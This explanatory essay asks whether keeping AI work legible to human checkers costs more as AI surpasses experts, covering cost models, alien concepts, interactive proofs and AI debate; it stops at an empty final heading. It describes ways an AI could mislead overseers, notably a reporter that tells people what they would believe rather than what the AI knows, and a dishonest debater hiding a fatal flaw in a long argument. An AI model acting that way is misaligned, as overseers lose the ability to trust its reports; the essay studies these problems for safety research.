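# Whether Keeping AI Work Legible to Humans Costs More as AI Surpasses Human Experts

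## What human legibility is, what it costs and what is disputed

Human legibility is the degree to which a person can follow a piece of work, such as a proof, program, diagnosis or plan, well enough to notice if it is wrong. People have usually written such work for readers of roughly their own ability. AI systems now produce proofs and code that few people can follow, and researchers disagree about how much effort following them will take as the systems pull further ahead. Some expect the effort to be modest now but prohibitive later. Others expect the tools for explaining and checking work to improve as fast as the systems that produce it.

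Most of these systems are language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text, and that write by predicting repeatedly. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Before it answers, a model can write out intermediate reasoning, called its *chain of thought*. These steps tend to raise accuracy, and they give an overseer something to read. But as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, the training mostly optimises for a correct final answer. The score does not measure whether a person can follow the steps.

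In several fields, AI systems already outperform people who might check their work. In a simulation using 304 hard cases from a medical journal, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a set of AI agents that question a patient and order tests much as a panel of doctors would, reached the right diagnosis in 83%. General practitioners and other non-specialists got 36% right, though Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026), a Hungarian news report, notes that the specialists who normally treat such cases took no part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive than world championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks,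 according to a brief news item, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). The evidence in mathematics is less settled. In June 2026, Nature reported that four AI systems fell short of top mathematicians on ten research problems from First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems with unpublished solutions. On ten new problems in October, ProofCouncil, another AI system, got nine right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organisers had changed both the problems and the scoring, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds.

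### Four properties that come apart

Researchers define "legible" in different ways. Roytburg and colleagues list earlier work that measured legibility by whether weak models can catch bad answers, whether a human can read the text, or whether an AI judge finds meaningless passages. A text can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict definition, under which the reader must follow the output well enough to spot any possible error.

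*Checkability* is narrower. It requires only that a weaker checker accept correct work and reject incorrect work, whether or not it understands either. Kirchner and colleagues define it with a prover π, which proposes a solution π(x) to each problem x, and a verifier v, which outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject:

- *Completeness:* for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- *Soundness:* for every prover π′ of the same model family and every x, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

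Soundness is the more demanding condition because it must hold even when provers try to fool the verifier. A verifier that accepts everything fails it. No real verifier meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for high rates of both in their experiments.

*Understanding* means grasping why a result holds well enough to use, adapt or extend it. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer.

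A five-line program illustrates the differences among all four. It sorts four numbers from smallest to largest. In the program, `order(i, j)` swaps the numbers in positions i and j if the first is larger.

```
order(1, 2)
order(3, 4)
order(1, 3)
order(2, 4)
order(2, 3)
```

A checker can establish that this program works without understanding why, by running it on all 24 possible orders of four different numbers and looking at the results. Reading the code alone is a much weaker safeguard. Changing the last line to `order(1, 2)` makes the program fail on 16 of the 24 orders, yet the code looks just as plausible as before, and a reader who happens to try one of the other eight orders finds nothing wrong.

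The program becomes legible with a comment explaining that lines one and two sort each pair, lines three and four bring the smallest number to the front and the largest to the back, and the last line orders the middle two. A reader can then see the error in the faulty version, because the smallest number is already in position 1 and `order(1, 2)` can do nothing. A reader can also have legibility without understanding. Given a printout of every step of all 24 runs, a patient reader would notice any false step but might finish with no idea how to sort eight numbers.

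Suppose, finally, that a computer found the five lines by trying random lists until one passed every test, and that a language model then wrote the comment as an account of how it had designed the program. The comment would be legible and would describe the program correctly, but it would be false about where the program came from. An accurate record would be a log of discarded lists, which would help nobody. People also give easy-to-follow reasons that did not produce their judgements. In an example from the forum essay *Limits to legibility*, someone has only a feeling that a productivity system will not help a certain person but, when asked to explain, cites a Twitter thread about research that failed to replicate.

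A proof can be computer-checked or well written and still be hard to understand. Proof-checking software such as the programming language Lean can verify every step of a proof. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, observes that such a check settles whether a formal statement follows from given assumptions, but not why the argument works or what its main ideas are. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that a human author's awkward remarks and unusually careful lemmas show where a proof is hard. AI polishing can remove those signs and make routine and difficult steps seem equally easy, so the text is pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

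### What the cost consists of

The cost of legibility has four parts:

C = P + E + R + L

*P is the performance given up for legibility.* Kirchner and colleagues observed this loss, called the legibility tax, as lower accuracy on school mathematics. A system that must write for a weaker reader may have to avoid its best methods.

*E is the cost of producing the explanation.* Certification is already cheap in some settings. The system in *KAPPA* (2026), which uses language models and Lean to check proofs in statistics papers, rechecked three revised research papers in 54 to 88 minutes each, for 15 to 31 dollars. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that translating a formal proof into natural language is relatively easy, but that the resulting text still serves certification. Writing for communication requires understanding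 the mathematical context and the audience, which the paper expects to be much harder to automate.

*R is human reading time.* Length drives it up. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI-generated proofs tend to rebuild arguments from basic elements where a mathematician would cite a known result, and suggests that this habit may explain their verbosity. Volume matters as well: Tao expects an era of "proof abundance" in which proofs arrive faster than anyone can referee or digest them. And an hour of reading has no fixed price. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the human cost of verifying a task as

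w(S) × t / S

where t is the time until the truth about the outcome reveals itself, S is the checker's accumulated experience, and w(S) is the wage that such experience commands. Experience shortens the check and raises the wage. If the wage rises faster than the speed, checking becomes dearer even as it becomes quicker. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease".

*L is the expected loss from errors that the reader misses.* It equals the chance that the work is wrong, times the chance that the reader fails to notice, times the damage. The worker's cost formula in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) omits this loss and includes only execution, checking and redoing work in which the check found an error. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers of medical trial manuscripts found only 27% of the errors that researchers had planted. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne.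 Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a new preprint in which the best AI model found 96% of the errors in those texts. The comparison favors the model because nobody had asked the reviewers for a complete list. Many may have stopped at the first fatal flaw, though they would still have missed the remaining errors.

Reducing one part of the cost of legibility increases another. A developer who avoids the legibility tax gets a stronger system, but readers then have to work harder to check its output, or someone is harmed by an error they miss. Measuring P alone therefore cannot show that the total cost of legibility has become low.

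### Three senses of "the cost grows"

The cost of legibility can grow in three senses. The first is absolute, where each piece of work takes more dollars or hours. The second is as a share of what the work is worth. Catalini and colleagues use this comparison in their model, which counts a task as affordable to verify only while the cost of verifying it stays below a budget tied to the task's value. By that test, a rising cost is harmless if value rises faster. The third is per unit of assurance, meaning the cost of a given improvement in the reader's chance of catching an error. This matters most to someone who must reach a fixed level of confidence before acting, however valuable the work.

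The three can move in different directions. All figures below are invented.

| | System near expert level | System far beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work (dollars) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Performance given up | 800 | 500 |
| Producing the explanation | 50 | 100 |
| Reading time, at 100 an hour | 400 (4 hours) | 3,000 (30 hours) |
| Expected loss from missed errors | 200 | 4,000 |
| **Total cost** | **1,450** | **7,600** |
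| Total as a share of value | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Share of errors that the reader catches | 90% | 60% |
| Spending per percentage point of errors caught | about 14 | 60 |

The expected losses assume that the weaker system errs 10% of the time and an uncaught error does $20,000 of damage, while the stronger one errs 5% of the time and an uncaught error does $200,000 of damage. The last row excludes those losses and divides the other three parts by the catch rate.

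Four correct calculations give different answers about whether legibility became more expensive. A developer who tracks only performance would report that its cost fell from 800 dollars to 500, while someone who pays the whole bill would see it rise fivefold. An investor would see the bill fall by nearly half relative to the value of the work, and a safety reviewer would pay more than four times as much for each percentage point of errors caught.

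Suppose a better explanation tool cuts the stronger system's reading time to 10 hours and restores the 90% catch rate. The total drops to 2,600 dollars, and each percentage point of errors caught costs about 18 dollars, not far above the figure for the weaker system. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can build such tools and keep doing so as the systems improve.

### The two views

On the *rising-cost view*, keeping AI work legible is easy near human level and becomes prohibitively difficult beyond it. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Carter worries that AI systems will express discoveries in concepts that do not map onto human ones. He uses chess as his example. For a while a human and an engine together beat either alone, but engines improved until the human partner added nothing, and players now trust moves they cannot fully explain. If science goes the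 same way, more reading time will not help, because readers will lack the concepts needed to follow the explanation. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) adds a simpler obstacle, proofs with more steps than anyone could trace in a lifetime. Catalini and colleagues make an economic argument that computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing work, while the human time needed to check it limits how far the cost of checking can fall.

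If this is right, the legibility tax measured in experiments should grow with the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the system that produces the work and the person or model that checks it. Checkers should do worse as that gap widens, even with help. The written reasoning of released models should become harder to use as the models get stronger, and the number of correct proofs that nobody can explain should grow.

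The *keeping-pace view* holds that the abilities that produce difficult work also help to explain it, split it into checkable parts and search it for errors. Tao calls the current record of AI exposition mixed, but he expects the exposition to improve considerably if AI tools become capable of research mathematics. He does not extend this prediction to the slow process by which a community digests and accepts a result. Carter himself proposes a "translation layer" of systems built to explain discoveries to people. Readers can also adapt. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* found that the AI's habits are partly predictable, so a mathematician who knows them can anticipate them. If this view is right, better training should shrink the legibility tax, weaker judges should still judge well once they have good tools, and people should be able to learn useful concepts from machines.

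The obvious weakness of the keeping-pace view is that it relies on AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checks can create false confidence when both systems share blind spots. In that case, the true catch rate would be far below the 90% shown in the table. The rising-cost view relies heavily on chess, which may be a poor guide in either direction. davidmanheim, in *davidmanheim's shortform*, suggests that the answer depends on the domain. People can mostly follow the games of the chess program AlphaZero, and a near-term superhuman city planner might stay legible because residents need to be able to find their way around the city. He is less confident that a superintelligent designer would stay legible.

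One can also doubt that people need to follow the work at all, since tests can establish whether a drug or a machine works. The economist Filipe Campante accepts this but replies that human expertise then moves into designing and judging the tests. Relying on tests gives up understanding but keeps checkability, which is reasonable where good tests exist but dangerous where the damage comes before the test result.

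A low cost when AI is near human level is consistent with both views. Telling them apart requires measuring how the cost changes as the gap between AI and human experts widens. The readers in those measurements need to have the best available tools, because the keeping-pace view applies only to readers who have them.

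## Arguments that superhuman systems will use concepts people cannot follow

Carter's worry that AI systems will express discoveries in concepts people lack has an older and more general version. Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, once drew a curve of how easy such networks are to understand as they get stronger. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a forum post that he presents as his own interpretation of what Olah believes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

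### Olah's curve

The curve has four stages:

- Simple models are clear. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient tells the reader how much one input contributes to the answer.
- Somewhat stronger models are confusing. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes.
- Models approaching human level become clearer. Olah found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.
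- Beyond human level, models become hard to interpret again, as they move to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

Olah later cautioned against taking the curve too seriously. In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the dip in the second stage, he wrote that he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. He does think that some image networks get harder to understand and then easier as they grow, but he calls his observations neither rigorous nor systematic. He also lists other possible explanations: weak networks may memorise quirks of their training data, they may pack several features into the same neurons, or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, argues in the same post that the curve is wrong for language models, because very small ones turned out to be fairly easy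 to interpret.

These observations all concern the first three stages. Only the final drop concerns superhuman systems, and it was a guess. Hubinger suspects that the drop appears only because the curve assumes an unaided human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer (a person with AI help), he thinks interpretability might keep rising or level off. That reply works only if the help lets the person follow the system. If the AI assistants understand the system and merely report that all is well, the person has a check on it but still cannot follow it.

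The curve also describes the inside of a network rather than the proofs or programs it produces. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Alien concepts make work less legible when the work itself uses them, or when a reader needs to know why the system chose a particular plan.

### Why better performance might mean stranger concepts

The argument behind the final drop goes roughly as follows:

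1. Training keeps whatever internal concepts improve a system's score. A concept earns nothing extra for being familiar to people.
2. Human concepts are one workable set among many. They reflect human needs, senses and brains as well as the world.
3. A system weaker than people can improve by picking up their concepts, especially if it learns from their writing.
4. A system stronger than people has to find further improvements elsewhere, and nothing holds it to the concepts that people use.

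*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay that uses Olah's curve, predicts that superhuman systems will use concepts unfamiliar to people in some fields but not others. There may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. New concepts are more likely in physics and mathematics, where people have replaced their own many times since the ancient Greeks. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialised domains, where they serve a purpose that nobody had before, just as people only need the concept of a pawn if they want to play chess.

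Step 4 has a gap, because a system can be superhuman just by being faster, remembering more or making fewer mistakes, while its reasoning stays familiar, even if it is long. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any person, yet its arithmetic requires no concept that a schoolchild lacks.

Step 2 faces a more general objection, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. On this view the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds will arrive at them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a limited version. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

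- *Mediation:* for someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature is an example. When a gas has settled in a closed container, an observer can determine its temperature from either of two well-separated portions. Once the observer knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide almost no further information about those in the other.

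If Λ is natural, it is a function of any latent with which Bob can fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. This is because Bob's latent must contain all the information that the two parts share, and Λ consists entirely of shared information. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, because Bob could use either one as his latent. If Alice is a person and Bob an AI, the theorem guarantees that her concept can be recovered from his, however strange his other concepts are.

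This helps the keeping-pace view less than it seems to. Natural latents do not always exist. The heights of two sisters are correlated, but there is no quantity that each height determines on its own. One modeller might explain the correlation by genes and another by childhood diet, with no guarantee that one explanation can be translated into the other. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob predict X₁ and X₂ equally well, which is false wherever a superhuman system predicts better than people. Even when a translation exists, it can take a lot of computing to carry out. A number determines its prime factors, for example, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computing.

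### Do capable systems converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) challenges step 2 with evidence from trained networks. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. Huh and colleagues argue that every extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer remain for capable general-purpose models. To test this, they found each item's nearest neighbours in one model and counted how many were also its neighbours in another. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models.

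Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance. They represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which inflates some similarity scores, and they have more layers, so researchers have more pairs to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance score by shuffling which items went together, then corrected for it. The trend towards greater overall similarity in larger networks largely disappeared, but different models still placed similar sets of items near each other.

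*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and concluded that they represent what they read in similar ways but reason about it differently. By one common measure, untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from the networks' design rather than from anything they learned about the world. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes part of the wider disagreement over whether models share representations to researchers using different criteria for "the same representation".

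Even if all AI systems came to use the same concepts, people might not share them. The closest test comes from vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of image-recognition networks with recordings from monkeys' visual neurons, and with maps of the image regions that people considered important for recognising an object. As networks became more accurate, their match with the monkeys and people first improved, then levelled off or got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that surpassed human accuracy, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

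This resembles Olah's final drop, and it occurs in everyday perception, where *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* described a drop as unlikely. But *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that better-performing vision models were more similar both to each other and to activity in the human visual cortex. The two projects used different brain data, which may partly explain why their results conflict. Neither tested whether a person could follow a network's reasoning.

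Linsley and colleagues also found that training networks to rely on the regions that people marked as important made the networks' decisions more like people's and improved their match to the neurons. So, at least in vision, the drift comes from training only for accuracy and can be avoided. What needs measuring is how much developers give up to prevent it.

### When an AI's categories do not match ours

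An *ontology* is the set of categories used to model the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why a mismatch between an AI's ontology and a person's could be dangerous. In its example, an AI guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans produce reassuring footage because a thief has tampered with the camera. The developers therefore use cases that people can judge for themselves to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

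Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One translates the AI's information into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and those are the cases the developers care about. In those cases, the second reporter's answer would be easy to read but would not reflect the AI's information.

Developers could try to find the part of the AI's model of the world that represents the diamond, but in the worst case no such part exists. Christiano and colleagues describe several ways this could happen, such as an AI that models atoms where people think of solid objects, or one that predicts society from principles that never mention individuals. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which people would not recognise the AI's categories as abstractions. They consider it possible that language models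 already reason partly in such categories, and that this reasoning will become harder to understand as models pass human ability.

One remedy is to have AI systems teach people what the systems know, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this could make the systems far more expensive to train. Training changes a network in whatever way reduces its errors, while people learn through arguments and experiments, and the two processes need not take the same effort. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less than training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

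They also give the best reply to their own argument, which is that recognising a correct explanation can be much easier than discovering it. People might need tens of thousands of years to work out the rules of our universe unaided. If aliens gave them code that simulates it, they could run the code, and its correspondence with everyday objects might "click into place" within a few years.

In the report, Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. This is sensible when designing a safeguard that has to work everywhere, but it does not let us estimate how often real systems will have an alien ontology, or how alien it will be.

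People can also change the concepts they use. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes new words for concepts found in machines. A word makes a concept easy to mention, but people can learn the concept only if it is close enough to what they already know to be taught. The history of science is encouraging, since teenagers now learn about genes, a concept that nobody had in 1800. But it is a biased sample, because school textbooks contain only concepts that some person managed to grasp.

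### Results with no short explanation

Another argument is that AI work could become harder to explain even if it uses only concepts people understand, because some processes may be *computationally irreducible*. This is the scientist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by carrying out every step. For example, suppose each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A child can learn such a rule, but if the process is irreducible, the only explanation for a cell's colour after a million steps is the full calculation.

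A counting argument similarly shows that short explanations cannot exist for everything. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of n yes-or-no answers, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions that are at least ten binary digits shorter than the list, so fewer than one list in 500 can have a description that much shorter. Most facts that interest people are far from random lists, so the argument does not show that those facts lack short explanations.

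If a process is irreducible, meaning it has no shortcut, even a superhuman system has to run it step by step, and anyone with enough computing power can check the result by rerunning it. If the system gets the answer faster, it has found a shortcut, and the question is whether people can learn it. Irreducibility is a reason to expect legibility to become harder to maintain only if stronger systems come to rely more on long, irreducible calculations. They might, since cheaper computing makes such calculations practical, but irreducibility itself does not imply that they will.

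A system can have a useful summary even if its details cannot be explained. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay sceptical of explaining large networks, accepts that simplified models of complex systems can make reliable predictions of limited scope. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, yet its temperature is easy to measure and to teach. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the molecules' chaotic motion helps make temperature a natural concept, because it removes every other connection between distant parts of the gas. A short explanation can cover the temperature, but someone who needs the path of a single molecule may have to accept a calculation without one.

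### What would test the argument

The premise that two good models can lack a simple translation between them is mathematical, but most of the other premises are empirical. Researchers could test whether superhuman performance requires unfamiliar concepts by training two versions of a system, one for performance alone and one that must also rely on human concepts, and comparing how far each surpasses the best people. If both surpassed them equally, step 4 would fail in that field.

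A test of the final drop would follow one family of systems from below human level to well above it, and compare each system with people instead of with other AI systems. It would need to correct for chance similarity, as Gröger and colleagues did, and examine reasoning as well as perception. Researchers have begun to test a separate question with chess players, which is whether people can learn the concepts. Teaching time is the useful measurement there, because a concept that baffles a reader at first adds little burden if the reader can learn it in an afternoon.

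Even if every premise held, the total effort needed to make a piece of work legible would be N × c, where N is the number of unfamiliar concepts in it and c is the effort of teaching each one. If N doubles with each generation of systems, the total doubles too when c stays the same, but it stays flat if better AI tutors halve c. The conceptual arguments give a reason to expect N to be above zero for systems far beyond human ability, so they explain how legibility could come to require more effort. They don't show how quickly that effort would rise, if at all, because they don't establish how fast N grows or c falls.

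## What complexity theory says about checking a stronger reasoner

Someone who cannot learn a system's concepts might still be able to check its conclusions. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, has exact results about when this is possible. Several of these results hold no matter how much stronger the system is than its checker, so they bear directly on whether checking must take more effort as the capability gap widens.

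### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the same data could check that length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip existed took researchers another fourteen months, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*.

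"Is there a round trip of at most 855,597 units?" belongs to a class of yes-or-no questions called NP. Every "yes" in this class has a certificate, here the trip itself, that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. P contains the questions a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. If the classes were equal, finding an answer would never be drastically harder than checking one.

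The assumption still stands, and recent work may strengthen it. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published claimed proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a Czech news report, notes that these proofs would not settle whether P ≠ NP. But the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

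An NP certificate can only prove a "yes" answer. Helsgaun's trip proves that a trip of that length exists, but nobody knows a general way to give a short, checkable proof that no shorter trip exists. Many important questions about AI work are also about whether something is absent, such as a security hole in a program or a dangerous side effect of a plan.

### Questioning an unlimited prover

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Kirchner and colleagues trained provers and verifiers in a related, practical setup. The verifier in an interactive proof can choose its questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare a consistent set of lies.

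Suppose the prover claims to have added up a formula's values over every combination of its inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. With 40 inputs there are more than a trillion combinations. Two inputs are enough to show the method:

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the total is 11. A cheating prover claims 12.

1. The verifier asks for the total over y, written as a formula in x. The true answer is 5x + 3, which gives 3 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1. Those add up to 11, so the cheat must send a different line, such as 6x + 3, whose values add up to 12.
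2. The verifier picks x at random from a million numbers, say 517,204, and asks the prover to defend the line's value there. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the cheat is almost certainly defending a false number.
3. They do the same for y. The verifier can then calculate g at the two random numbers itself and catch the lie.

For a similar formula with 40 inputs, the verifier needs 40 rounds instead of a trillion additions, and a cheating prover goes undetected with probability at most 40 in a million.

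Adi Shamir extended this idea in 1992 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in many board games, as long as the number of moves is limited. (Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. If they were equal, the theorem would still be true, but the verifier could solve all these problems alone.)

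The prover in Shamir's theorem can have unlimited computing power. The verifier's work depends on the size of the question, so a stronger prover does not make the same question harder to check. This refutes the claim that a wider capability gap must always make checking harder. But the theorem applies only to questions with a precise mathematical form.

The last step of the example shows why. The verifier had to calculate g at x = 517,204. If g depended on a person's judgement of whether a passage in a contract was fair, x = 0 and x = 1 could stand for two passages, but x = 517,204 wouldn't stand for anything. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains the general problem by treating human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The proof of IP = PSPACE fails for computations that consult an oracle, and earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa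 and Guan shows that no single-prover method can handle all such computations efficiently. The verifier has to check every oracle answer if the result depends on all of them.

Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers, whose size grows roughly with 1/ε. For example, if the result can tolerate errors in up to 1% of the answers, 300 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding an error when more than 1% are wrong. The full protocol must also prevent the prover from changing its account of which questions it asked. Its most efficient versions assume that a cheating prover has limited computing power, and they rely on cryptography that nobody has proved secure.

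### Debate as decomposition under dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through *debate*. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which one was more truthful and useful. Because one debater wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Longer debates can settle harder questions. A polynomial-time judge who hears no statements can only answer questions in P. One statement can supply a certificate, which lets the judge answer questions in NP, and a reply extends the range further. With polynomially many statements, the judge can decide anything in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the judge consults an oracle.

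Debate is powerful because it splits a disagreement until it is small enough to judge. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, report the result of a computation with 1,048,576 steps. Alice's result is wrong because she made an error at step 700,001, and Bob's is correct.

| Halvings so far | Steps still in dispute | Where the dispute lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
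| 2 | 262,144 | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 131,072 | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| 10 | 1,024 | a range containing 700,001 |
| 20 | 1 | 700,001 |

At each stage, Alice states what the computation had produced at the midpoint of the disputed section. Her mistake is in the second half if that statement is right and in the first half if it is wrong, so Bob picks that half and they repeat. After 20 halvings, the judge checks the one remaining step and finds it wrong. Alice cannot escape by inventing midpoints, because if a section starts with a correct result and ends with a false one, so does one of its halves.

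Doubling the length of the computation adds one halving, so a computation of about a billion steps needs 30 halvings. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge's work is this small in general. In the paper's version, Alice writes down the result of every operation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For 1,048,576 operations, the judge reads the 20 binary digits that give the disputed operation's location and three more for its two inputs and its output.

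More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of digits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They estimate around 20 for an input of a million digits. That is optimistic for some problems, since their proof bounds the number by the logarithm of the size of the judge's original checking procedure, plus three. For a procedure with a trillion operations, the bound is about 43. Both numbers are so small that they would strongly support the keeping-pace view if human reading time were all that mattered.

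However, these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know which half is wrong at every stage. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but acknowledge that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found a way for a dishonest debater to beat an honest one of similar ability. They ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules to block tricks such as evasion and ambiguous wording. Even then, the dishonest debater could often make a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

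Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, arguing that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but cannot reliably tell which. Being able to tell each time the range is split would be enough to factor the number.

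The illustration assumes that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, which nobody has proved but which also doesn't appear to have been disproved. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have disproved a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler disproof. None of the debate theorems discussed here depends on that hypothesis.

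Now suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,048,576 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which one. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps for a separate reason. But in the halving game he has to guess at each of the 20 splits, so his chance of reaching the bad step is one in 1,048,576. Otherwise the judge sees a correct step and Alice wins.

Checking more steps barely helps. If the judge examines 1,000 steps chosen at random, the chance of finding the flaw is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the judge has to examine about 996,000 steps, which takes nearly 2,800 hours at ten seconds each. If 1% of the steps were wrong, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of finding an error. Random checking is therefore least useful for arguments that a very small number of errors can invalidate.

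The judge can't rely on Bob's claim that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a perfectly good argument. Checking individual steps gives the judge little help in telling a good argument from a bad one, because almost every step in the bad one is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example itself would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. Their physics arguments were harder to dismiss. The liar builds one by repeatedly picking a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say but has about an even chance of being false if the liar's answer is wrong. The liar does not need to know which of these claims are false.

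The unfamiliar concepts discussed earlier can cause this problem. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts keep the reasoning short, but an argument for a layperson can't use them. Barnes and Christiano point out that a model could face the same difficulty. The version of its argument that people can follow may be so long, and so unlike its own reasoning, that the model can't find errors in it either.

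How fast the work of checking grows then depends on whether the debaters can find flaws. Suppose the human-checkable version of an argument doubles in length with each generation of systems. If the debaters can locate errors, each generation adds only one more step of cutting the argument in half. If they can't, each generation doubles the amount of checking. Whether debaters can locate errors is a much more precise question than whether debate works, and experiments could help to resolve it.

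### Two repairs and their prices

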